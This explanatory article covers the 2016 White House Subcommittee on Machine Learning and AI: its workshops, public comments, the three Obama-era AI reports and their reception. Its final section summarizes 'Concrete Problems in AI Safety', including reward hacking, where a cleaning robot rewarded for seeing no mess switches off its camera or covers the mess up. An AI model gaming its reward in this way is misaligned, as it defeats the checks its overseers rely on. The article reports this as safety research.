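# The 2016 White House Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence and the Obama-Era AI Reports

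## How the Subcommittee was set up and how it gathered evidence

The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence was an interagency committee that the White House set up in May 2016, in the last year of Barack Obama's presidency, to follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and coordinate federal agencies' AI activities. The effort around it produced three documents. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), or Policy Report, surveyed the technology and made 23 recommendations. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, or Research Plan, came out the same week in October and set priorities for federally funded research. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), or Economy Report, followed in December and covered jobs and wages.

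The initiative followed several years of rapid progress in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program derives a decision rule from data instead of having programmers write it. On a popular image-recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. Agencies were encountering the technology in cars, drones, hospitals and courts, and no single office was responsible for it.

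### Where it sat and what it could do

The Subcommittee reported to the Committee on Technology, one of five committees through which the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) worked in 2016. The NSTC is a cabinet-level council that coordinates science policy across the government. It is part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work directly for the president. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the president on science, manages the NSTC and supplied most of the people who ran the AI work.

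Bodies of this kind advise, coordinate and recommend. In a later charter, the National Science and Technology Council directed its committees to plan across agencies, identify priorities and clear documents, and left approval of major actions to the director of OSTP. The charter does not let a subcommittee issue regulations or spend money on programmes, and those powers stay with the agencies that send members.

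Ed Felten, the Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer, announced the new body on 3 May 2016 in a post that Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reproduced. It would meet for the first time the following week, Felten wrote, and would work until the end of the administration to bring AI into government services. The formal charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, about six months past that end. Michael Garris, one of the co-chairs, gave these dates in a slide presentation. Garris, in *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, also listed the Subcommittee's seven functions:

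1. advise the Committee on Technology, the NSTC and the Executive Office on federal AI efforts;
2. coordinate the use of AI in government operations;
3. support and advise NITRD (Networking and Information Technology Research and Development), the programme that coordinates unclassified computing research across agencies;
4. help agencies work together on policy, research, testing, standards, education, training, privacy and outreach;
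5. make AI part of federal efforts to diversify the technical workforce;
6. publish a strategic plan for unclassified AI research, in consultation with NITRD;
7. report to federal officials on unclassified uses of AI in government and on its development in industry.

The only publication on that list is a research strategy. The Policy Report, which got more attention, was written under the general duty to advise. The list is also limited to unclassified matters, although intelligence agencies held seats on the subcommittee.

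The Subcommittee's members included twenty departments and agencies, among them Commerce, Defense, Education, Labor, State, Transportation, the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, NASA and the Social Security Administration. Seven offices of the Executive Office of the President were also members, including the Council of Economic Advisers and the National Security Council. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission were not. The Subcommittee continued beyond its first charter, and a later NSTC charter gives it an end date of 31 December 2021. The membership in that charter includes Agriculture and Interior but no longer includes Labor, Treasury, Transportation or the Council of Economic Advisers. The later group looks more like a research committee than the 2016 one, which included economists.

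John Holdren directed OSTP and chaired the NSTC. Megan Smith was the U.S. Chief Technology Officer, a post inside OSTP, and signed the Policy Report's cover letter with Holdren. Felten co-chaired the Subcommittee for OSTP. Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory), co-chaired it for Commerce and also sat on the NITRD task force that drafted the Research Plan. Terah Lyons, a policy advisor to Smith, was executive secretary and the contact for public comments. By 2017 Garris's fellow co-chair was Daniel Oates, a foreign affairs officer at the State Department.

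### The five workshops

OSTP gathered evidence from outside government by holding public workshops and asking for written comments. The workshops ran from late May to early July.

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | AI, law and governance | National Economic Council; University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Computing Community Consortium |
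| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council; New York University |

By the National Science and Technology Council's count, more than 2,000 people attended the five workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the livestream of the Washington workshop alone. The co-hosts also organised separate meetings or conference sessions, which government staff attended.

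"We are nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI," Felten said in Seattle, according to MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016). Ryan Calo, a law professor who helped organise the day, said the idea was to use other government tools, such as coordination among agencies and purchasing. One panel discussed an algorithm for predicting future offenders that appeared to be racially biased. Several academics proposed making companies that collect big data and use AI "information fiduciaries", with legal duties of good faith towards the people concerned. Kate Crawford, a social scientist at Microsoft Research, argued that public institutions would need staff who understand the limits of AI systems. The NSTC later made much the same argument about regulatory agencies.

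The Washington meeting had the clearest influence on the Policy Report. *White House OSTP Report* (Wright and Hager, 2016) lists the meeting's themes as cities, the environment, health and public welfare, and the Policy Report's chapter on public benefits draws on the talks. The meeting covered the treatment of combat wounds at Walter Reed, traffic systems that cut waiting times by up to 25 percent in some places, and the tracking of whales and turtles from photographs. For the Walter Reed and traffic examples, the NSTC cited speakers' slides. This evidence was quick to gather and probably good enough to show what AI might do, but some of it came from people describing projects in their own fields.

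The Palo Alto event was part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, a government gathering for founders and investors. Stanford News (2016) named the faculty members Russ Altman and Fei-Fei Li as co-chairs and Smith as keynote speaker. More than 300 people attended the four-hour event, which had 15 speakers, according to an account that Guess quoted on the trade site Dataversity.

In Pittsburgh, the public day followed a smaller technical workshop on 27 June. The workshop's speakers included Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft (Carnegie Mellon University, *Recorded Sessions*, 2016). The next day, 17 technical experts were due to discuss how to engineer AI systems that stay safe and under control. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016), published beforehand, described the problem of how a self-driving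 car should hand control to a human driver in a construction zone on a rainy night. Jason Matheny, from the intelligence community's research agency, and John Launchbury, from the Pentagon's, spoke at the public session and also served on the task force behind the Research Plan.

Official and semi-official texts differ on whether there were four workshops or five. Felten originally announced four, and Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) lists every city except Palo Alto. OSTP evidently added the Stanford event later. The host university's press release still called the Pittsburgh workshop "the third of four", and a Federal Register notice of 27 June still gave the total as four, four days after the Palo Alto meeting. By September, Felten and Lyons (2016) were counting five, as does the Policy Report.

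### From the New York workshop to the AI Now Institute

The last workshop, "AI Now", had the longest-lasting influence. Crawford chaired it with Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research Group, and it focused on the next five to ten years. According to the AI Now Institute, about 100 experts met privately for a day and then joined a free public programme in the evening. The topics were inequality, labour, health care and ethics. NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) reported that Crawford called these "the structural issues of the present". Google Open Research and Microsoft Research supported the event, so two of the companies whose products were under discussion helped to pay for it or run it.

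A year later Crawford and Whittaker held a second symposium, at the MIT Media Lab and without the White House. In their opening talk, preserved in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), they said that the federal process "has stalled" and that OSTP no longer took an active part in AI policy. The same evening they announced their own research body, with the American Civil Liberties Union as its first partner. New York University celebrated the launch of the AI Now Institute on 15 November 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* described the institute's field as the social implications of AI, including civil rights, biased data, safety and labour. The institute's advisory board included Nicole Wong, a former deputy chief technology officer under Obama.

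### The Request for Information

In Seattle, Felten had promised a Request for Information, a formal notice in which a federal office asks the public for written comments. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in the Federal Register on 27 June. Four of its eleven topics repeated the workshop themes: law and governance, public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. In others, OSTP asked more practical questions about which research gaps mattered most, what training scientists would need, how universities could keep their AI faculty, which data sets would speed up development, and whether prizes or advance purchase commitments could steer AI towards social needs. The eleventh topic was open to any other comments. Responses were limited to 2,000 words and due by 22 July, less than four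 weeks after publication.

OSTP received 161 responses and published them on 6 September. Somewhat fewer people or groups took part. In the collection, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), respondents 5, 6 and 7 are the same person, and respondents 12 and 13 are one student's comment printed twice. Some entries are a single line, such as the advice to use "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A self-described truck driver warned that AI research would automate one of the most common jobs in the country.

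Longer submissions came from companies, trade groups, professional societies and research institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from very advanced AI, sent in two. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* includes extracts from the responses of Google, Boeing, OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. IBM asked for a system of best practices to earn public trust, while the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, wanted OSTP to dispel "alarmist myths" about unemployment and human extinction, as FedScoop's *Experts* reported.

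The National Science and Technology Council found a "general consensus" among commenters that broad rules for AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. Commenters preferred to adapt existing law, for instance by letting vehicle safety rules evolve to cover self-driving cars. Companies had an obvious interest in that answer. MIRI also recommended against broad regulation and asked for safety research instead. Its view carries more weight because it feared the long-term consequences of AI far more than most respondents did.

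Some commenters dissented from the consensus. One individual wanted legislation to put AI technology in the public domain, arguing that proprietary systems would endanger democracy. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, suggested that government consider whether some settings need limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions. The consensus matched what Felten had said in Seattle a month before the notice appeared, so the comments may have confirmed the administration's position but were almost certainly not its source.

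### Three documents and a conference

The Subcommittee wrote the Policy Report while it gathered evidence. Drafting ran from May to September, according to the dates on Garris's slides, starting in the month of the first workshop. The Committee on Technology then reviewed the report and concurred. The NITRD task force drafted the Research Plan between June and September.

The White House timed both reports for the Frontiers Conference, a one-day presidential event on science and technology that the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon co-hosted in Pittsburgh on 13 October. Hundreds of scientists attended. The Policy Report came out the day before the conference, and EPIC (2016), a privacy organisation that had campaigned for open algorithms, told its readers that Obama would discuss the issues there. A few days later, Wright, Hager and Mynatt (2016) observed in *Thoughts from White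 House Frontier’s Conference* that the Research Plan had received less press than the Policy Report.

The Economy Report came out of the Policy Report, which recommended that the White House publish a study of AI's economic effects by the end of 2016. The administration published it on 20 December, after the presidential election, with a month left in office to act on the findings. Garris's slides credit the report to OSTP. OSTP wrote the White House announcement with four other offices, including the Office of Management and Budget and the Council of Economic Advisers.

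## What the reports recommended on regulation, fairness, weapons and jobs

The National Science and Technology Council addressed 19 of the Policy Report's 23 recommendations to federal bodies and the other four mainly to companies, schools and professional groups.

| Addressee | Recommendations | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government as a whole | 3, 8, 11, 13, 20, 21, 23 | Help agencies use AI; automate air traffic management; watch progress abroad; fund basic research; plan and deepen international engagement; finish a policy on autonomous weapons |
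| Federal agencies | 2, 5, 6, 16, 17, 22 | Release data; bring in technical experts; check AI that informs decisions about people; review grant terms; plan for cybersecurity |
| Department of Transportation | 7, 9 | Increase the sharing of safety data; keep adapting the rules for cars and drones |
| The Subcommittee and other NSTC bodies | 4, 10, 14 | Connect the government's AI practitioners; monitor milestones; study the AI workforce |
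| Executive Office of the President | 15 | Publish a report on automation and jobs |
| Mainly outside the federal government | 1, 12, 18, 19 | Look for socially useful applications; keep government informed; teach ethics; develop safety engineering |

Fourteen of the recommendations are for study, monitoring, sharing or coordination. Two concern spending, two concern expert staff and one concerns teaching. Only four (numbers 9, 16, 17 and 23) directly concern the rules for building or using AI, and the executive branch could start on all four under its existing powers. The council did not propose a new regulator or statute.

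*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* came closest to proposing a new institution in recommendation 3, which suggested research bodies modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The reason was that research budgets varied widely between agencies. The National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion and the Department of Labor had $14 million, so the department responsible for low-paid workers could hardly test whether AI might help them.

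### The rule for regulating AI products

For products that contain AI, such as cars and aircraft, the council set out an order of reasoning:

1. Weigh the risks that AI may reduce against those it may increase.
2. If existing regulations cover a risk, ask whether they already deal with it adequately.
3. If they do not, adapt them.
4. If the changes would raise compliance costs or slow useful innovation, look for ways to lower those burdens without harming safety or fair competition.

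The first step protects useful products. A regulator who counted only new dangers might ban a self-driving car for one crash that a person would have avoided, even if the car prevented ten others. The second step is weaker because it assumes that some existing regulation covers the risk. The council did not explain what an agency should do when none does, which is when the case for new law would be strongest.

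The council used cars as its main worked example. It expected automated vehicles eventually to be safer than human drivers and perhaps to prevent most of the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads each year. It also noted that programmers find some rare situations hard to specify. For instance, software that simply obeys traffic law will not cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, as a skilled driver would.

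The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already enforced vehicle standards and could recall unsafe cars, so the task was to adapt its rules. In September 2016 the Department of Transportation issued guidance with a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for states. The guidance also explained how the agency could interpret current rules flexibly and grant limited exemptions for testing unusual designs. The department discussed new powers it might seek later, so it had not ruled out legislation for cars.

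The harder problem was getting evidence that an automated car is as safe as a human driver. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million vehicle miles. If an automated car has that same death rate, *p*, per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*pn*). To be 95 percent confident that a car does no worse than people, a tester needs it to drive far enough without a death that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. The chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so the car must drive about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 470 million miles.

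*Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that RAND's researchers used a slightly higher human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that 275 million miles without a death would be needed. In April 2016, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles, according to a statement by Paddock quoted in Fortune (2016). That is less than half a percent of the required distance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety specialist Peter Ladkin looked back at calculations of this type in December 2025 and found nothing outdated in them. Larger fleets cover the miles faster, but the calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout, and developers keep changing the software.

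Recommendation 7 asked the Department of Transportation to work with industry on sharing data. Airlines pool incident reports, but carmakers had no comparable system, and only fatal accidents were consistently reported. Near misses are far more common than deaths, and measuring the rate of an event a thousand times as common takes only a thousandth of the miles. Near misses are a useful substitute only if they are a good guide to fatal crashes, which nobody can check without the pooled data. Shared records would also give developers more of the rare cases that a machine-learning system needs to train on.

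The Federal Aviation Administration had already taken a similar approach to drones. From August 2016 it allowed commercial flights of craft under 55 pounds, in daylight, below 400 feet, within the operator's sight and not over people. It planned to relax those limits as evidence of safe operation accumulated.

### Fairness, education and the workforce

The administration's work on fairness began before the Subcommittee existed. In 2014 the presidential adviser John Podesta led a 90-day review of big data (the large-scale collection and analysis of personal information). The review was mainly about privacy, but PBS reported that discrimination emerged as an unexpected concern when officials met business leaders and privacy advocates. Civil rights leaders described employers who mapped where job applicants lived and rated them accordingly. The resulting report warned that companies might "digitally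 redline" unwanted groups (quoted in Orrick, *White House Big Data Review Addresses Discrimination, Privacy Risks*, 2014). Redlining was the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones. The report recommended that civil rights and consumer agencies build technical expertise, much as recommendation 5 later did for regulators.

A second report, in May 2016, dealt directly with civil rights. It separated problems with an algorithm's input data from problems with how the algorithm works, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination*. The report also stated that algorithmic systems "are not infallible", a passage that EPIC's *White House Report Points to Risks with Big Data* (2016) highlighted.

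The National Science and Technology Council also explained how bias can arise when neither the developers nor the data are biased, using an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. A website trains a model on its users to detect false names. The model correctly learns that, across the whole population, a first name that appears only once is more likely to be invented. But some of the users belong to a minority of 500 people with its own set of names, and each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a particular one. A person with that name has about a 60 percent chance of being the only one on the site. In a majority group of 100,000, an equally common name would have around a hundred holders, so the model would not flag it. The model is therefore more likely to mistake the minority's real names for false ones, simply because the group is small.

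Perfectly representative data would not fix this, so the council relied heavily on testing. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, had told the Pittsburgh workshop that developers should list the bad outcomes they could think of and write special tests for each. As a warning, the council cited a photo-captioning program that labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla" even though it had scored well on photos overall. Targeted tests on faces would probably have caught that error, but developers can write such tests only for outcomes they think of.

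In Recommendation 16, the council asked federal agencies to take extra care when using AI to make or inform important decisions about individuals, and to have evidence that the system is effective and fair. Recommendation 17 applied the same idea to state and local governments through federal grants. This was practical because many of the police forces and courts that used contested prediction tools were not federal, and agencies could require transparency and evidence as a condition of the grants. But the council told agencies only to "review the terms", and neither recommendation applied to private employers or lenders.

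The later Economy Report went a little further on private hiring. It noted that companies were training software to find applicants who resembled their successful staff, which could shut out people unlike the current workforce. It suggested that additional statutory or regulatory protections might need exploring. This was the closest either report came to proposing a law on AI.

The council also connected bias with who builds the systems. Women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates, down from 37 percent in 1984. They made up 13.7 percent of participants at a leading machine-learning conference in 2015. Commenters argued that more diverse teams would notice more problems, although the council accepted that research on this was still limited. The council called for a study of the size, quality and diversity of the AI workforce (Recommendation 14) and asked schools and universities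 to teach ethics, security, privacy and safety alongside AI (Recommendation 18). It added that good intentions would also need to be backed by technical methods.

### Weapons and cybersecurity

The administration had a policy on autonomous weapons for the Defense Department and wanted one for the whole government. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, from November 2012, covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. It neither forbids nor encourages them, but it requires rigorous testing and training. Senior officials must approve a lethal system of this kind before formal development begins and again before troops receive it.

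The council held that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, however it chooses its targets. The law's two most important principles are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants and attack only military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, some states wanted to focus on whether people kept "meaningful human control". The council objected that nobody had defined the term. It also opposed grouping autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones, which a person controls. In Recommendation 23, the council asked the government to complete a single policy consistent with humanitarian law.

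This approach has the advantage of relying on law that already binds states, so it needs no new treaty. However, it leaves open how a reviewer could establish that a machine will judge proportionality correctly in a situation nobody tested. The council's account of rare driving situations suggests that this would be hard.

The council was more optimistic about cybersecurity. Secure systems are expensive because they require expert labour, and the council hoped that automation would give many more systems strong protection. As evidence, it cited DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which held its final on 4 August 2016. The competing programs had to find, evaluate and patch software flaws without human help, and DARPA released their code for others to study. The council acknowledged that AI would also help attackers, and in recommendation 22 it asked AI and security staff to consult each other.

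### Jobs and the Economy Report

Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, gave the administration's economic argument at the New York workshop in July. His biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". Productivity, or output per hour of work, largely determines how fast living standards can rise. American productivity had grown by 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 but by only 1.0 percent a year in the decade after 2005. By one estimate across 17 countries, industrial robots had added 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1993 and 2007. Furman wanted more gains of that kind, but he also warned that automation could widen inequality and push some people out of work altogether, as the Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016) reported.

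The Economy Report's most quoted figures are two estimates of the share of jobs that automation threatened over the following decade or two. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, put it at 47 percent, while researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put it at 9 percent. The estimates differ mainly because the researchers used different methods. Frey and Osborne had AI experts judge which occupations technology could feasibly replace, and then counted the people employed in them. The OECD researchers looked at the separate tasks within each job. A bookkeeper who also advises clients might count as replaceable by the first method but not by the second.

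Both methods estimated the greatest risk for workers with lower pay or less education. Using Frey and Osborne's ratings, the White House stated that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour, 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. The accompanying chart labels the same numbers as median probabilities of automation, which is a different measure, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In the OECD analysis, 44 percent of American workers without a high school degree held highly automatable jobs, against 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. These estimates rely on judgements made before programs could write fluent prose or working code, which casts the most doubt on the low risk estimated for educated workers.

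The Council of Economic Advisers made its own estimate for driving jobs, finding that self-driving vehicles could eliminate or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million of them. It started with 3.7 million jobs that consist largely of driving and weighted each occupation by how much of it a self-driving vehicle could replace. It gave heavy-truck drivers a weight of 80 to 100 percent and school-bus drivers, who also look after children, 30 to 40 percent. The council stressed that it had not subtracted any new jobs from the total and that the change might take decades.

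None of these numbers is a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne estimated what technology could do, and employers may adopt it slowly or never. The White House also pointed out that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while others create slightly more. Losing even 47 percent of jobs evenly over twenty years would mean losing only about 0.6 percent a quarter. This comparison is somewhat too reassuring, because a cashier whose shop closes can usually look for work at another shop, but not if the whole occupation disappears. Workers displaced in earlier decades still earned at least 10 percent less ten or more years later.

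The White House proposed three strategies:

- **Invest in AI.** Fund research, support competition and develop a larger and more diverse workforce.
- **Educate and train.** Expand early education, make two years of community college free and increase job-training funds sixfold. The last step would raise annual spending from $3 billion to $18 billion, matching Germany's share of national income, and retrain another 2.5 million people a year.
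- **Support workers.** Strengthen unemployment insurance, which reached fewer than one in three unemployed people, and restore 26 weeks of benefits in every state, with up to 52 more where job losses were severe. Add wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work.

Much of this would have needed money from Congress.

### How critics received the reports

*Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017) was the fullest early assessment. It compared the American documents with a May 2016 draft by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee and a report that the House of Commons science committee published the day after the Policy Report.

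| | United States | European Parliament committee | House of Commons committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Adapt existing rules | Combine existing law, possible new law and a voluntary charter for robotics | Keep a light touch and begin work on new frameworks |
| New body | None | European Agency for Robotics and AI | Standing Commission on AI |
| Jobs | Training and a stronger safety net | Monitor job trends; consider a new tax | Close the digital skills gap |
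| Research | Detailed federal strategy | More funding | Continued funding, without a strategy |

Cath and colleagues praised the American workshops, the attention to diversity and the research strategy, which neither European document matched. They mainly objected that the White House relied on innovation and private companies to define good AI. They wrote that fitting AI into existing regulation looked like forcing "new round pegs into old square holes", and they preferred the European proposals for standing bodies. All five authors worked at the Alan Turing Institute, where the British commission would have been based, and included a disclosure about the institute.

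The best argument for regulating AI through existing agencies is that a general AI law would have to define AI, and the National Science and Technology Council had found no clear line between AI and ordinary data processing. A road-safety agency can judge a car without that definition. This is a good argument for cars and aircraft, but it works less well for hiring or credit scoring, where a standing body could at least have looked for harms that no existing agency was responsible for.

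Cath and colleagues also found that many of the Economy Report's proposals had little to do with AI specifically. The White House had largely answered this in advance by arguing that help had to cover the whole economy, because nobody could predict which jobs would go or separate AI's effects from those of trade and other technology. That argument seems right for unemployment insurance, which pays out whatever the cause of a layoff. Retraining is harder to defend this way, since someone has to choose what to teach.

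Civil liberties groups wanted more openness about how algorithms reach decisions. EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* quoted the council's statement that AI should be open and understandable, and mentioned EPIC's own campaign for algorithmic transparency and its lawsuit over drones, but made no direct criticism. The Policy Report offered much less than a right to inspect an algorithm. The council argued that a model may have hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters, and that publishing them all would not explain a decision. But it also described how outsiders could test a system with invented cases, and it could have asked agencies to require such tests. Cath and colleagues likewise faulted the report for recommending no specific methods of transparency.

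Pressure also came from those who feared that too much worry would hold the technology back, such as the Center for Data Innovation, which complained about "alarmist myths". The car example is a strong answer to anyone who would extend that concern to argue that even hiring experts and reviewing grants were premature in 2016. Without incident data and staff who could interpret them, regulators would have had no sound basis for approving even a safe vehicle, and its maker would have had to wait. *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) returned to the comparison five years later, with two of the same authors, and still concluded that the United States had more to improve than the European Union.

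## General AI, superintelligence and long-term safety in the 2016 documents

The Policy Report devoted about a page to the possibility of machines surpassing human intelligence. The National Science and Technology Council used the term General AI for a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. AI systems in 2016 were all Narrow AI, built for particular tasks such as translation or strategy games. The council described the fear that a sufficiently intelligent system could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until people could no longer understand or control the result, with human extinction as the worst case. The council considered this runaway process far from certain, and thought that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after it passed the human level.

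### The case for leaving superintelligence out of current policy

The council's reasoning had three premises:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The right policies for the near and medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best preparation for the speculative risks is to deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

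It concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was a long way off. Decades of attempts to make narrow systems more general had made little progress, because each application seemed to need its own methods. Optimists also had a poor record; in 1957 the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. This is a fair reason to distrust predictions that General AI will arrive soon. But the council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That finding is an equally good reason to doubt a confident forecast of a long wait. The council reported that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

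Its forecasts were also hard to reconcile with each other. In the cover letter, Holdren and Smith called broad human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the chapter on monitoring progress cites a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents gave at least even odds of General AI by 2040. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same every year from 2016, even odds by 2040 would imply a chance of 1 − (1/2)^(20/24), or about 44 percent, by 2036. For the chance by 2036 to be only 10 percent, the yearly chance would have to stay near half a percent until then and jump to almost 14 percent for the next four years. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain but did not explain why Holdren and Smith were so much more confident.

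The disagreement has continued since the report. General-purpose models now write software, translate and work through hard mathematics, but forecasts of when AI will match professionals in every field still range from a few years to several decades away. The later dates would support the report's premise that general AI was at least decades away.

The second premise had good support in 2016. Even MIRI had advised against broad regulation, though partly because experts were uncertain about the future of AI. It also warned that designers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety, and it wanted governments to encourage cooperation between countries and companies, a task that is less pressing if the fears are groundless.

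If General AI is decades away, a government can fund research, hire experts and change course later. A government that expected a dangerous system within five years would have reason to inspect laboratories, slow the most capable projects or negotiate with rival countries. One that was sure the fears were mistaken would not have that reason to do so.

In September 2026 American leaders were openly arguing over such a choice. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up, as the Associated Press reported in *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing companies, publicly agreed. President Donald Trump accepted a need for some regulation but said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that he wanted to stay ahead of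 China. Part of this dispute is about whether the danger is real. Under the second premise, that question should have made almost no difference to policy. The council did limit its claim to the near and medium term, though, and it was probably right for the first few years.

The third premise does not cover how much to spend. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten should fund far more research on control than one that puts it at one in a million, even if both fund the same kinds of work. The council did not name a sum for this research.

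### Watching for milestones

Because deferring the problem is safe only if someone notices when it is getting closer, the council asked the Subcommittee to monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones (recommendation 10). It also recommended that the government watch progress in other countries (11) and that industry keep the government informed of its own progress, including milestones that companies expected to reach soon (12). The council suggested tracking progress through repeated surveys of experts, prediction markets, and trends in papers and patents.

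At the workshops and meetings, officials had asked researchers what would show that General AI might be approaching. They got three kinds of answer.

| Sign of progress | Example from 2016 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One system handles broader, less structured tasks | A robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning | Language models cover a wide range of office tasks, which is weak evidence about physical housework |
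| One method replaces several | A single method for applications that used to need different ones | Largely reached: closely related neural networks process text, images and sound |
| Transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others | A model trained to translate English to Spanish quickly learns to translate Chinese to French or write Russian poetry | Reached: the same language model can do all of these |

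The researchers chose their signs well, since the last two describe fairly closely how the technology later developed. But the council did not say what officials should do when a milestone was reached. It told the Subcommittee to keep the list up to date but only to "consider" reporting to the public, "when appropriate", so the Subcommittee could follow the recommendation without publishing any milestone reports.

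In 2016 academics and commercial laboratories that published their findings did most of the basic research. The council warned that if competition made the laboratories more secretive, monitoring would become harder and public concern might grow. Recommendation 12 relied on companies to volunteer information, and a company in a close race has the most to lose by doing so. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 instead required developers of the most powerful models to share key information with the government, as Obama noted in a statement that Santa Cruz Works reposted in *Obama on Biden's Executive Order*.

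### What the Pittsburgh workshop contributed

Most of the Policy Report's technical material on safety came from the Pittsburgh workshop. Experts there told officials that concern about safety and control was one of the main obstacles to using AI in the real world. Once a system leaves the "closed world" of the laboratory, it will encounter objects and situations that its designers never anticipated.

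Several speakers referred to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a new paper whose first author was the same Dario Amodei. The National Science and Technology Council quoted its five problems at length. The paper illustrates each with a cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Its designers want to prevent this without listing everything it must not disturb.
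- **Reward hacking.** A robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its camera or covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can ask people about their belongings only now and then.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

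None of these requires a machine more intelligent than a person. This fit the council's third premise, because work on a clumsy cleaning robot might also help with far more capable systems.

Andrew Moore advised listing bad outcomes and testing for each because AI algorithms are opaque. Engineers who cannot read a system's reasoning can still check what it does. The vase problem concerns bad outcomes that nobody thought to list.

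Other participants wanted AI practitioners to learn from the engineering of aircraft, power plants and bridges. Engineering fields typically begin as a craft that relies on intuition, pass through a commercial stage with rules of thumb, and mature when they have established theory and professional training. Much of machine learning was still closer to a craft. In recommendation 19 the council asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to continue progress towards a mature field of AI safety engineering, but it did not mention funding. In written comments excerpted by MIRI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had asked for someone to create the discipline and fund research in it.

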